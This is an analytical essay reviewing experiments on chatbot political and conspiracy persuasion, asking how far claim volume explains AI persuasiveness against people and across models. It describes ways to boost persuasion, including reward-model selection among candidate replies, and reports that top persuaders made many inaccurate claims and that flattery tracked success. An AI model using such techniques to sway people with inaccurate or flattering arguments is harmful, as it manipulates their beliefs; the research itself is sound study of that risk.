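The 44% is the improvement from the baseline (step 4) to the version with claims (step 3), divided by the improvement from the baseline to the upper bound (step 5). Suppose, with invented numbers, that the baseline accounts for 60.0% of the variation in final opinions, the version with claims for 61.1%, and the upper bound for 62.5%. Knowing the condition adds at most 2.5 percentage points, and predicted claims add 1.1 of them. Dividing 1.1 by 2.5 gives 44%.

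In this example, the number of claims accounts for 44% of the differences between conditions but only 1.1% of the differences between people's final opinions. The calculation can't explain why some people change their minds and others don't, because it uses the same predicted number of claims for everyone in a condition, even if one person's opinion moves by 30 points and another's doesn't move. The phrase "44% of the variability in persuasion" is easy to misread as describing those individual differences.

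When the researchers included only models that their developers had post-trained, such as GPT-4o and Grok-3, the share rose to 75%. One plausible reason is that the other models include some very small ones, which may differ in more basic ways, such as whether they can hold a coherent conversation. Capable chatbots differ less in these ways, so the number of claims can account for more of the remaining variation. Hackenburg and colleagues give no interval for either figure.

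The paper's discussion section rounds the 44% to "approximately half" of the explainable variance and calls it "attributable" to the number of claims. That wording is too strong, because the regression's 44% includes the effects of anything that rises and falls with predicted claims across conditions. If chatbots that make more claims also write longer replies or answer objections more directly, part of the 44% is due to the length or the answers. Even if all of it were due to the number of claims, more than half of the explainable variance between conditions would come from something else.

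## Does claim volume explain why bigger or specially trained models persuade more?

Claim volume explains only part of why these models persuade more. The number of claims predicts most of the gap in persuasiveness between the average chatbot in the *Science* study and the most persuasive ones, but only about a seventh of the persuasiveness that reward-model selection added to open models. It probably explains little of the gap between very small models and large ones.

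### What a larger model gains

Hackenburg and colleagues compared 17 models that had received no persuasion training. Each tenfold increase in training computation was associated with a 1.59-point increase in persuasion (interval 1.07 to 2.13).

The cleanest comparison is among ten open models, which anyone can download and retrain. The researchers post-trained all ten on the same 100,000 ordinary conversations unrelated to persuasion, so differences in post-training can't explain the results. Among these models, a tenfold increase in scale was associated with 1.83 points more opinion change (interval 1.42 to 2.25). The smallest model, with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), moved opinions by 1.24 points, while the largest, a version of Meta's Llama with 405 billion, moved them by 8.70.

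Among models that their own developers had post-trained, the trend was only 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85, which is consistent with either a small loss from scale or a gain like the one among open models. Each company uses its own undisclosed post-training methods, and these differences can hide the effect of size. For example, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although outside estimates put them at the same scale. Excluding conversations that used reward-model selection, the gap was 3.15 points.

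Post-training probably explains the difference, but OpenAI has not published what it changed between the two versions. Two Qwen models provide clearer evidence because both start from the same 72-billion-parameter model. The version with the researchers' generic post-training moved opinions by 6.26 points, while the version with the developer's post-training moved them by 8.68.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model with 100 times the computation of the largest models of May 2025 would gain 3.19 points, less than the gap between the two GPT-4o versions. Even this estimate may be too high, because it extends a line that gets much of its steepness from very small models. The line is nearly flat among developer-trained models, the kind being forecast.

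### Could scale work through claims?

Hackenburg and colleagues list model scale among the factors that increased persuasion to the extent that they increased the number of claims. Their supplement doesn't report claim counts by size for the open models, so readers can't check this directly, but a rough calculation suggests that claim volume cannot be the main reason larger models persuade more.

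The largest open model was 7.46 points more persuasive than the smallest. Across prompts, the researchers found 0.30 points per claim, and at that rate the gap would take about 25 extra claims per conversation. But conversations in that experiment averaged about four claims. The largest open model took part in about a fifth of the conversations, so even if it had made every claim in the experiment, it would have averaged about 20 per conversation.

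Small and large models differ in more than claim volume. Of the people assigned to the smallest model, 10.6% left before giving a final opinion, compared with 3.1% for GPT-4o, which suggests that many found the conversation hard to put up with. The fact-checking model rated only 40% of the smallest model's claims as accurate, compared with 74% for the largest open model.

In the same experiment, when two conditions had the same total number of claims, the one with an additional inaccurate claim was 3.45 points less persuasive on average. Inaccurate claims are probably a sign of a weak model that also argues badly and loses track of its argument, since one false statement is unlikely to cause so large a drop by itself. When models differ greatly in size, a count of their claims therefore leaves out much of what affects how persuasive they are.

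### Two ways to train a persuader

In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tried two kinds of persuasion post-training on two Llama models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 405 billion. The first, fine-tuning, taught the models to imitate conversations that had proved unusually persuasive.

To choose these examples, they first discarded conversations from six small models that had persuaded people less than a single written message from GPT-4o did. For the rest, they predicted each participant's final opinion from their initial one, the policy, and details such as age, education and party. They kept the quarter of conversations in which people had moved furthest beyond the prediction, and trained the Llama models on 9,270 of these conversations.

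Fine-tuning added 0.26 points, a difference that chance could explain. The way the training examples were chosen may be why the gain was so small. Someone's opinion can shift more than predicted because the chatbot argued well, but also because she had barely thought about the policy before. If the shift happened because the policy was new to her, a model trained to copy the chatbot's replies learns nothing useful from it.

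The second method was reward-model selection. The researchers cut 56,283 conversations from the first experiment into partial ones, ending after the first turn, the second, and so on. They then trained a copy of GPT-4o, the reward model, to predict from each partial conversation how persuasive the whole one would be. To stop it from learning accidental patterns, they also trained it to predict the participant's next message, any "thumbs up" for the latest reply, and ratings of the conversation for enjoyment, learning, argument quality and empathy.

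In live conversations, the reward model chose among 12 candidate replies at each turn, or 20 in the third experiment.

Selection worked much better than fine-tuning, adding an average of 2.32 points across the two Llama models (interval 1.89 to 2.75). The small model gained most, rising 51% from 5.93 to 8.97 points. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive AI this way. This conclusion goes slightly beyond the experiment, because a specially trained GPT-4o picked the small model's replies. Someone would need to repeat the test with a small reward model to show that a laptop is enough.

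Using a reward model to select replies increased persuasion less for commercial chatbots. It added 0.80 points in the third experiment (interval 0.33 to 1.26) and had no detectable effect in the second. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these chatbots write more consistent replies, so the reward model has less variation to select from.

### How much of each gain the extra claims predict

Selection also raised the number of claims per conversation, by 1.15 in the Llama models and by 0.32 in the commercial models in the third experiment, though the second increase narrowly missed statistical significance. Hackenburg and colleagues correctly point out that the larger rise in claims came with the larger rise in persuasion, but the increases are not proportional.

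Each prediction in the table below is the number of extra claims in that comparison multiplied by 0.30 points, the slope across prompts. These predictions are not from the study. The figures for whole models weight the eight prompts equally.

| Comparison | Extra claims | Predicted gain, points | Measured gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, Llama models | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Reward-model selection, Llama models | 1.15 | 0.35 | 2.32 |
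| Reward-model selection, third experiment | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| March 2025 GPT-4o against August 2024 GPT-4o | 7.8 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Grok-3 against August 2024 GPT-4o | 11.9 | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| Most persuasive conditions against the average | 16.9 | 5.1 | 6.5 |

The fine-tuning row is inconclusive because the measured gain is too uncertain to distinguish 0.13 from zero or from 0.5. Claim volume clearly doesn't explain most of the gain from reward-model selection, since the extra claims predict only about 15% of it in the Llama models and 12% in the commercial ones.

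Additional claims could explain the whole gain from selection in the Llama models only if each one moved opinions by 2 points in those conversations. Even 0.41 points per claim, the highest rate for the information prompt, would leave four-fifths of the gain unexplained.

It seems more likely that selection improved the replies without adding many claims. All 12 candidates came from the same model under the same prompt, so they probably contained similar numbers of facts. Suppose one candidate gives the Dunmarsh resident the cost of the new signs, and another gives her the 40-second increase in the average Eastlow journey. Each makes one claim, but only the second addresses her worry about delays. A reward model that selects the second makes the chatbot more persuasive without changing its claim volume.

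Participants' reports fit this explanation. Selection in the Llama models raised agreement with "I feel like I learned a lot" by 3.28 points out of 100. Across prompts, each additional point of agreement was associated with 0.40 more points of persuasion. At that rate, the increase would predict a persuasion gain of about 1.3 points, more than half of the actual 2.32-point gain. People may have learned more from better-chosen claims, although changing their minds could also have raised their ratings.

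### Differences between commercial chatbots

The third experiment allows a further test, because its four chatbots differed widely in how many claims they made.

| Chatbot | Claims, information prompt | Claims, other prompts | Effect, information prompt | Effect, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 10.9 | 2.9 | 10.4 | 8.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 22.3 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 10.5 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 27.8 | 9.4 | 15.4 | 11.8 |
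| Grok-3 | 35.3 | 13.0 | 11.8 | 9.0 |

Among the three OpenAI chatbots, the two that made more claims were also clearly more persuasive. The newer GPT-4o's extra claims predict about two-thirds of its persuasive advantage over the older version. But Grok-3, which made the most claims under both kinds of prompt, came third in persuasion, barely ahead of a chatbot that made about a quarter as many. Its claims were the least accurate of the four chatbots', which might partly explain why it wasn't more persuasive.

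Yet all four chatbots, including Grok-3, became more persuasive under the information prompt. Asking a given chatbot for more facts therefore predicted persuasion better than comparing how many facts different chatbots used. Comparisons between companies' models also reflect everything else their developers did differently.

Results from later models complicate even the advice to ask for facts. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 participants and seven newer chatbots. In the first experiment, run in August 2025, four chatbots argued for lower college fees for illegal immigrants or against a higher minimum wage. Half of the conversations used the same information prompt as the *Science* study, and the rest used a plain instruction to persuade.

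Chen and colleagues measured the percentage of people who ended up on the chatbot's side, not movement on an opinion scale. For GPT-4.1, that share rose by 12.7 percentage points under the information prompt and by 17.1 under the plain one. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and xAI's Grok 4 did slightly better with the information prompt, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Overall, the information prompt had no detectable advantage.

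If that prompt made GPT-4.1 produce more claims, as it did for all four chatbots in the table, then GPT-4.1 was less persuasive when it made more claims. The test covered only two policies, compared with 707 in the *Science* study, and perhaps the plain version of GPT-4.1 already used plenty of evidence. Still, the result suggests that the relationship between claim volume and persuasion in one generation of models may not hold in another. The results also partly match the earlier ranking, with Claude the most persuasive on both policies and Grok again near the bottom.

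### The most persuasive combination

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how persuasive a chatbot would be if it combined the best model, prompt, training and personalization. They used a random forest, much as they did for the 44% figure, to predict how much each conversation would change the person's opinion. They then took the 500 conversations with the highest predicted change and measured how far those people's opinions had actually ended up from the control group's.

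The effect was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. Among people who initially disagreed with the policy, it was about 26 points, compared with 15.2. The 500 conversations averaged 22.5 claims (22.1 in the preprint), compared with 5.6 overall, and the fact-checking model rated 30% of those claims inaccurate.

At 0.30 points per claim, the difference of 16.9 claims predicts 5.1 of the 6.5 extra points, or nearly four-fifths. This is the best result for claim volume outside the prompt comparisons, but it is not independent evidence, because the slope comes from comparing prompts and the most persuasive conditions probably rely heavily on the information prompt. Under that prompt, GPT-4.5 alone reached 15.5 points and the newer GPT-4o reached 15.4, so the remaining choices can have added little.

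The prediction also assumes that each extra claim adds as much persuasion at high counts as at low ones. In the third experiment, which supplied the most persuasive chatbots, the information prompt's rate was 0.16 points per claim. At that rate, the extra claims would account for only 2.7 of the 6.5 points, or about two-fifths. Claim volume could therefore explain most of the advantage of the most persuasive conditions, or less than half of it.

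### What would show that claims are the mediator

In its simplest form, a mediation analysis splits the total effect of a cause into two parts:

total effect = *a* × *b* + direct effect

In the study's Llama models, reward-model selection adds 1.15 claims (*a*), and each additional claim moves opinion by 0.30 points (*b*). Their product, about 0.35 points, is the part of the effect that works through claim volume. The direct effect is the remaining 1.97 points of the 2.32-point total.

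The estimates of the total effect and *a* are well supported because a computer randomly chose which conversations used selection. The estimate of *b* is weaker. It should measure the effect of adding a claim while everything else stays the same, but the 0.30 comes from prompts that also changed what the chatbot argued and how. The formula also assumes that a claim is equally persuasive with and without selection. If selection makes each claim more relevant, the two parts can't be separated as cleanly.

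Four rival explanations remain for the persuasion that goes with a higher count:

- **Length.** Replies with more claims may also be longer. Selection did not work by prolonging the conversation, since the small Llama model sent 5.9 messages on average with selection and 6.4 without it, but each message may have had more words.
- **Fluency.** A larger or better-trained model writes more coherently, and people may trust it more for that reason.
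- **Relevance.** The same number of facts will do more if they address what this listener is worried about.
- **Choice of argument.** Some arguments for a policy are better than others, however many facts support them.

Measuring these and adjusting for them statistically would help but would not be enough. Selection changes relevance, and relevance may affect both how many claims the chatbot makes and how far opinion moves. If it does, holding relevance fixed would remove part of the effect the analysis is meant to divide up.

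An experiment could get around this by having a program count the claims in the 12 candidates at each turn and letting the reward model choose only among those with the same number. If selection still added about 2 points, the gain would not depend on claim volume. If the gain shrank to almost nothing, the 15% estimate would be badly wrong. A third group could receive the candidate with the most claims, whatever its score, to test whether a higher count persuades people without reward-model selection.

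## Does claim volume explain why AI persuades more than people do?

Claim volume probably explains much of AI's lead over human persuaders, but not all of it. In their 2026 contest, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI made roughly eight times as many claims as its strongest human opponents, and that its lead over them disappeared when it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did. Even then, the AI made more than twice as many claims as the people it tied with. Those people seem either to have persuaded more with each claim or to have persuaded in ways that a claim count doesn't measure.

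AI's lead over people in persuasion is recent. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person. When GPT-4 had personal details about its opponent, it was more persuasive in 64.4% of the pairings that were not tied. But a 2025 meta-analysis of seven studies found AI and people about equally persuasive on average, according to Tadepalli (2026) in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* Experienced debaters also did about as well as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which won 51.2% of its 100 debates in *This House Debates AI*. But raters decided who won those debates, and a debater can win without changing anyone's opinion.

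### How people competed with AI

Hackenburg and colleagues released their study in June 2026 and added a follow-up survey in November. Three of the study's four experiments measured opinions, in 16,088 conversations with 4,055 listeners, and the fourth measured donations.

Each listener rated one of ten UK policies, and a web application then randomly assigned them in real time to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a control chat. The persuaders wrote in strict turns, typically for six turns and 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell listeners whether their partner was a person. The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, all using the information prompt from the *Science* study.

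The researchers tried to make the human side as strong as possible. They ran a four-round tournament in which 1,154 survey workers held 9,475 conversations, and invited roughly the top tenth to compete against the AI. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters voted on which ten policies to argue for. The canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

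| Human persuaders | Number | Pay and preparation | Effect, points | AI's lead, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 an hour, plus £10 for the top tenth; no preparation | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 an hour, about £8 more per conversation, prizes up to £1,000; 13 earlier conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour, prizes up to £1,000; a week's notice of the policies | 6.9 | 5.9 |
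| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour, about £8.50 more per conversation, prizes up to £1,000; three weeks' notice and about eight paid hours of research | 8.3 | 4.6 |

For each conversation, persuaders earned a bonus of £15 multiplied by their effect as a share of the AI's, so a debater half as persuasive as the AI earned £7.50. Every lead in the table is statistically significant. The smallest, over the debaters, has an interval from 3.1 to 6.1 points.

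That 4.6-point lead over the debaters is based on AI's average across all three opinion experiments. In the debaters' own experiment, the chatbots led by 6.0 points. The 6.0-point gap is the right baseline for judging whether coaching helped, because the researchers also compared the coached debaters with the AI in their own experiment.

Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that the averages hid a few people who were as persuasive as the AI. They made 318 estimates of individual persuaders' effects in the first two experiments, counting debaters separately before and after coaching. The highest was 9.9 points, 4.0 below the AI's average. Their statistical model pulls extreme individual results towards the group average, which could hide an exceptional person. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were above the AI's by a margin that would usually count as significant, but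 chance would produce about 16 if everyone were exactly as persuasive as the AI.

In 71% of the human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the listener's values or open questions than on facts. AI also led these persuaders by 6.0 points, so trying to compete with AI on facts does not explain why people were less persuasive.

The chat interface put people at a disadvantage. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and they also stopped human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. Debaters took about 95 seconds to produce an average message of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. If pasting had been allowed, a debater with a file of prepared paragraphs could have sent far more facts in the same time. Some of the AI's advantage in claims may therefore come from the ban on pasting, which a campaign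 office would have no reason to impose on its staff.

### Coaching the debaters

In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 returning debaters a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could talk to the AI, read its prompt, and reread their past conversations to see how far each listener's opinion had moved. They could also see what the AI would have written in their place at any point in those conversations. They spent two four-hour sessions with the tool and then argued for the same policies again.

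The debaters came back with longer messages and 54% more claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5. The AI's lead over them shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1. The researchers call the lack of a significant improvement surprising, and at first it looks like evidence against claim volume as the explanation.

But the 54% increase was only about 1.6 claims per conversation, which implies that the debaters went from roughly 3.0 claims to 4.6. At the *Science* study's rate of 0.30 points per claim, 1.6 more claims should add about half a point. The measured gain of 1.0 is compatible with that prediction, with no gain, and with a gain four times as large. The coaching result is therefore very weak evidence about whether claims matter. A test of the account would have needed the debaters to make something like 15 or 20 claims, and nobody can type that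 many at 54 words a message.

### Slowing the AI down

In the other test, the researchers lowered the AI's throughput, the amount of text a persuader can produce in a given time, instead of trying to raise people's. They aimed for replies of 51 words after 92 seconds, based on the debaters' messages in the first experiment.

The delay was easy to impose. The application drew each waiting time at random from a bell-shaped distribution with the extremes cut off. Length was harder, because the models followed word limits only loosely, and some kept writing too much while others wrote too little. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore changed each model's word limit every day, using this formula:

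next limit = (*E* − *p* × *M*) / (1 − *p*)

*E* is the debaters' average message length, *M* is the model's average so far, and *p* is the share of the planned conversations already collected. If a model has averaged 60 words over the first 40% of its conversations and the goal is 51, the next limit is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words. If the model then averages 45 words over the remaining 60%, its overall average will be 51. The method matches only the averages, so a single reply could still be much longer or shorter than a debater's. In the end, the capped AI averaged 55 words.

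The table compares the four kinds of persuader. The debaters' claim counts are inferred from the published increase, and each persuader's gap is measured against the uncapped AI in the same experiment.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Claims per conversation | Points behind uncapped AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters before coaching | 54 | 95 | about 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | about 4.6 | 4.1 |
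| Capped AI | 55 | 92 | about 12 | 4.2 |
| Uncapped AI | 294 | under 1 | about 37 | 0 |

The cap made the AI 4.2 points less persuasive (interval 2.8 to 5.5), and its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (interval −1.7 to 1.6). Because the application randomly assigned listeners to the capped or uncapped AI, the cap must have caused the drop. This result is the strongest evidence that AI's lead depends on throughput. Conversations with the capped AI lasted 6.4 turns, almost the same as the 6.5 with the uncapped AI, so shorter conversations can't explain the drop.

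The experiment is weaker evidence about claims. The cap removed about 25 claims from the average conversation, but it also removed four-fifths of the words, including explanations, answers to objections and sympathetic remarks, and slowed every reply. The experiment didn't test an AI that wrote 294 words containing 12 claims, or one that wrote short replies instantly, so it can't show how much of the 4.2 points each change accounts for.

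An AI can use fewer words and remain almost as persuasive if it keeps most of the facts, as Costello and colleagues found when they asked their chatbot to be brief. But its shorter replies still averaged nearly 200 words, almost four times the length of the capped AI's.

### What the claim counts predict

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that losing text matters because claims are lost with it. They predicted that, if so, the cap would mainly reduce how informative listeners find the AI, and claim volume would predict persuasion by people as well as by chatbots.

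Listeners noticed the missing information most, so the first prediction held. They rated their partner on seven items after each conversation. Under the cap, the ratings for strength of argument and for how much the listener had learned both fell by about 11.8 points out of 100. The ratings for feeling understood and for enjoyment fell by a little over 6 points each, and listeners rated the AI 7.5 points more human. However, a general sense of having been persuaded can affect such ratings. In the donation experiment, listeners rated the AI above the canvassers on all 14 items about how their partner had tried to persuade them, and the researchers acknowledge that this may partly reflect a feeling of having been convinced.

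To test the second prediction, they plotted the average number of claims against the persuasive effect for 13 kinds of persuader in the first two experiments. They used a logarithmic scale for claims, on which going from 5 to 10 counts as much as going from 20 to 40. A straight line on this scale accounts for 89% of the variation in average effect (R² = 0.89).

A fit that close is less impressive when the points form two clusters. AI made many more claims than people did and was more persuasive, so a line through both groups would fit closely even if something other than claim volume explained the difference in persuasion. The fits within each group are more informative, and they were just as close, at 0.89 among people and 0.90 among the AI versions.

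But the first two experiments had only four groups of human persuaders: random laypeople, tournament winners, and debaters before and after coaching. If there were no real relationship, four points would still produce an R² of 0.89 or more about 6% of the time by chance. The groups also differ in skill, pay and preparation. A debater who has spent eight hours reading about carbon taxes will probably cite more figures than a random survey worker, but will also know which objections to expect. The fit among AI versions includes the capped AI, which made fewer claims and persuaded less, so part of that fit may just be the effect of the cap counted a second time.

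Persuaders who make more claims usually write more, so length might explain their persuasiveness better than the number of claims does. When Hackenburg and colleagues put word count and claim count into one model, claim count had the stronger association with persuasion. That favours their account, but other things that come with claims, such as relevance or a better choice of argument, could still explain the association.

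Their most direct test was whether AI has any advantage left once claims are taken into account. They predicted each listener's final opinion from the logarithm of the number of claims and whether the persuader was human. If AI also won by being more patient or better at answering objections, people should still be less persuasive than AI at the same number of claims. With the capped AI excluded, people were 0.9 points behind, with an interval from 3.0 points behind to 1.1 ahead, so AI's lead had nearly disappeared.

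This result depends heavily on the assumed curve. The debaters averaged about 3 to 5 claims and the uncapped AI about 37, so few human conversations can have had as many claims as a typical AI one. The model therefore has to extrapolate from the debaters' lower claim counts to the AI's range, and a different curve would give a different estimate of the unexplained AI advantage. The interval is also wide enough to allow an unexplained advantage of 3 points, about half of the AI's original lead over the debaters. Nobody assigned the number of claims, so differences between listeners could also distort the comparison.

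Adding the capped AI helps because it made fewer claims, which puts it closer to the human range. The remaining gap then reverses, with people 1.4 points ahead of AI at the same number of claims (interval from 0.1 behind to 3.0 ahead). Hackenburg and colleagues treat this difference as indistinguishable from zero, which is only just correct by the usual standard.

### The tie between 5 claims and 12

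That 1.4 points probably comes from the comparison between the coached debaters and the capped AI. They were equally persuasive, although the debaters made about 4.6 claims per conversation and the AI about 12.

A rough calculation shows that a logarithmic effect of claim volume fits these results badly. The uncapped AI made about eight times as many claims as the coached debaters, which is three doublings, and was 4.1 points more persuasive. If claim volume explains that whole gap, each doubling adds about 1.4 points. The capped AI was about 1.4 doublings above the debaters, so it should have been 1.9 points more persuasive than they were. The measured difference was 0.0, with an upper bound of 1.6.

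The mismatch is larger if the calculation uses only the AI's results. Cutting the AI's claims from 37 to 12 made it 4.2 points less persuasive, or about 2.6 points for each halving. At that rate, the capped AI should have led the debaters by 3.6 points.

How serious this problem is for the claim-volume account depends partly on how persuasion rises with the number of claims, and it is less serious if the rise is linear. The cap reduced the AI's persuasive effect by about 0.17 points for each claim it removed, close to the 0.16 points per claim in the third *Science* experiment. At that rate, the capped AI's seven or so extra claims would add only about 1.2 points, and the experiment can't rule out a lead of that size.

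The answer also depends on how accurately the pipeline counts people's claims, since the *Science* study's check of it included no text written by people. Chatbots tend to put a figure, a place and a date in one sentence, whereas a person typing quickly may mention the same fact in half a line and assume that the reader knows the rest. If the pipeline missed half of the debaters' claims, they made about nine, and a tie with an AI that made 12 would not be surprising. Having people count the claims in a few hundred of the debaters' messages would show whether it did.

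If the counts are right, the debaters were more persuasive per claim. Their conversations also had fewer turns, averaging 4.7 compared with 6.4 for the capped AI. They made about 1.7 claims per 100 words, compared with the AI's 3.4, so they used more of their words for something other than facts.

Perhaps the debaters used their words for reasoning. Suppose the Dunmarsh resident says that a 20 mph limit would make her late for work. The capped AI might reply with the 40-second delay in Eastlow, the fall in collisions and the cost of the signs. A debater might give only the 40-second delay, then ask whether she would notice it on a journey that already varies by five minutes with the traffic lights. The debater makes one claim to the AI's three, but uses the rest of the message to answer the resident's objection. Years of competition train debaters to do this, and a count of claims doesn't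 measure it.

The uncapped AI still persuaded more than the human debaters did, because it wrote five times as much per message. This more than made up for any advantage the debaters had per claim.

### Does AI win by sounding certain?

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. They had people take a ten-question quiz while a partner tried to persuade them to choose the right or the wrong answer. The partner was either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another person, and both the quiz takers and the human persuaders earned money for success. Quiz takers chose the answer their partner argued for 67.5% of the time when the partner was Claude and 59.9% of the time when it was a person. Claude's lead was larger when it argued for wrong answers (10.3 percentage points) than for right ones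 (3.5).

To find out why, Liu and colleagues counted three kinds of words in the chats. Maximizers, such as "completely" or "totally", express an extreme degree. Boosters, such as "deeply", are strong but less absolute, and hedges, such as "maybe" or "probably", express doubt. The researchers then ran a mediation analysis on these three counts, total word count, and how positive or negative the language was. Only the maximizer count was a statistically significant mediator, and Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude's advantage may come from how readily it makes extremely confident statements.

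The sizes of the estimates support a different reading. In that analysis, Claude led by about 7.9 percentage points. Maximizers accounted for 1.4 of those points (interval 0.7 to 2.7), less than a fifth, and the number of words accounted for 4.8 (interval −1.4 to 10.9). The best estimate for words is more than three times the one for maximizers, but it was not statistically significant because it is so imprecise. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and people about 14, a five-to-one ratio much like that between the uncapped AI and the debaters in the 2026 contest. Liu and colleagues did not count fact-checkable claims, but the extra words may well have included many more of them.

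Their second experiment weakens both explanations. DeepSeek v3 used maximizers even more often than Claude and wrote more than three times as many words as people did, but it was not significantly more persuasive than people overall. Maximizers again appeared to mediate part of its effect, which suggests that something else in its replies made them less persuasive. However, the human persuaders came from the first experiment, so the comparison was not randomized. The researchers also warn that counting words ignores how a persuader uses them, and that maximizers may be a proxy for unmeasured features of AI writing.

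Hackenburg and colleagues tested the certainty explanation on their own conversations. Their AI used fewer maximizers and boosters than the human persuaders, so if confident words persuade, they should have helped the humans more. The AI also used fewer hedges, and adjusting for all three did not reduce its persuasive advantage.

That is a convincing reply for policy arguments, but both findings could be right. Each quiz question has a correct answer, and a listener who doesn't know it mostly has to judge whether the partner does, so hearing "It is definitely B" is a reason to choose B. A partner's certainty gives the Dunmarsh resident much less reason to change her mind about a speed limit, because her opinion also depends on how she weighs her journey against other people's safety.

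### Trust in the machine

The cap may also have changed whom people thought they were talking to. A 294-word reply that arrives in under a second is a strong sign that a machine wrote it. Under the cap, that clue disappeared and listeners rated the AI as more human. If people more readily believe facts from a chatbot, as Jillian Fisher suggested to Science News, the cap would have removed that advantage along with the extra claims.

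People seem to follow AI advice more readily than human advice in some settings. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave participants questions on topics such as physics and probability, then let them discuss some with an adviser for up to five minutes. In the experiment that compared AI and human advisers, participants trusted the AI 83% of the time and the humans 65%. A record of good advice also helped the AI advisers more than the human ones. However, the AI and human conversations differed in content, so the gap may not come from trust in machines as such.

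Jones and colleagues also found that flattering the listener was the strategy most strongly associated with advisers' success. A compliment contains no fact-checkable claim. The association may not be causal, since an adviser may find it easier to praise someone who is already starting to agree.

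## Is the number of claims itself the cause, and how much does one more add?

Chatbots become much less persuasive when researchers stop them from using facts and reasoning, so the content of their arguments clearly matters. Whether the number of claims matters in itself is less clear, because every prompt or cap described so far that changed the number also changed something else. In most of the comparisons that come closest to isolating the number, one more claim is associated with 0.1 to 0.4 points of extra persuasion, and part of that is probably due to the other changes.

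To get more claims, a researcher has to ask the AI for them, and the AI then writes an argument that differs in other ways too. An instruction to avoid facts usually rules out reasoning as well. Each experiment therefore tests several changes at once, but the changes vary between experiments, so comparing the experiments gives some idea of which changes matter.

### Taking the facts away

Costello and colleagues tested AI persuasion on conspiracy theories. In their first experiment, 1,290 American adults described a theory they believed and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, with an average of 81.8. They then chatted with GPT-4 for three rounds, and in most versions it tried to talk them out of the theory. With the standard instructions, belief fell by 10.9 points. In another group, the researchers told the AI not to use evidence, alternative explanations or reasoned argument, though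 it could still say that the theory was false. Belief then fell by only 3.8 points, and some of that might have happened anyway, since belief fell by 1.4 points in a later control group that discussed an unrelated topic.

The fact-free chatbot made a different kind of argument, relying on stories, analogies and sympathy. In 91% of its first messages it appealed to empathy, for example by asking the believer to think of the victims and first responders of 9/11.

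Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran similar tests before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. A chatbot argued for one of the two leading candidates, and participants placed themselves on a 100-point scale between the two. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), the publisher's press service. The researchers measured the gap between participants whose chatbot supported one candidate and those whose chatbot supported the other.

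| Election | Gap with standard instructions, points | Gap without facts or reasoning, points | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 10.0 | 4.2 | 5.9 (2.5 to 9.3) |
| Poland | 9.9 | 2.2 | 7.7 (3.7 to 11.8) |

These gaps combine movement in two directions. A single chatbot moved people about 5 points towards its candidate with the standard instructions, and between 0.4 and 2.5 points without facts. In Poland, stopping the chatbot from personalizing its arguments reduced the gap by only 1.6 points, a difference that chance could explain.

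The results for stated vote choice are less consistent. In Canada, a chatbot supporting the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, raised the share of people who said they would vote for him by 9.8 percentage points with the standard instructions and by 2.9 without facts. In Poland, Lin and colleagues found no statistically significant loss in first-round vote choice for either candidate.

One Polish result suggests that an AI without facts can push people away from the candidate it argues for. When it argued for Karol Nawrocki, his own supporters moved 3.3 points towards his opponent. Perhaps they expected reasons and took the lack of them as a bad sign. If so, the fact-removal experiments exaggerate what facts add, because they compare an AI that uses facts with one that puts people off.

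Neither study provides much evidence about the effect of the number of claims. Both compare plenty of evidence with almost none, so the results would look the same if one good fact produced the whole effect and the rest added nothing. Costello and colleagues accept that their instruction removed several things that go together, including facts, sources and precision.

### Fewer claims, same kind of argument

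A better test keeps the evidence but varies the amount. Two other versions of the conspiracy conversation came close to this. In one, the researchers asked the AI to be brief. In the other, they told it to inform people about the evidence rather than persuade them, and it made more claims than it did under the standard instructions.

| Version | Claims per conversation | Specific empirical claims | Fall in belief, points (95% interval) |
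|---|---|---|---|
| Told only to inform | 33.2 | 17.7 | 11.6 (7.9 to 15.3) |
| Standard | 26.2 | 12.5 | 10.9 (8.7 to 13.1) |
| Short replies | 17.7 | 7.9 | 13.8 (9.6 to 18.1) |
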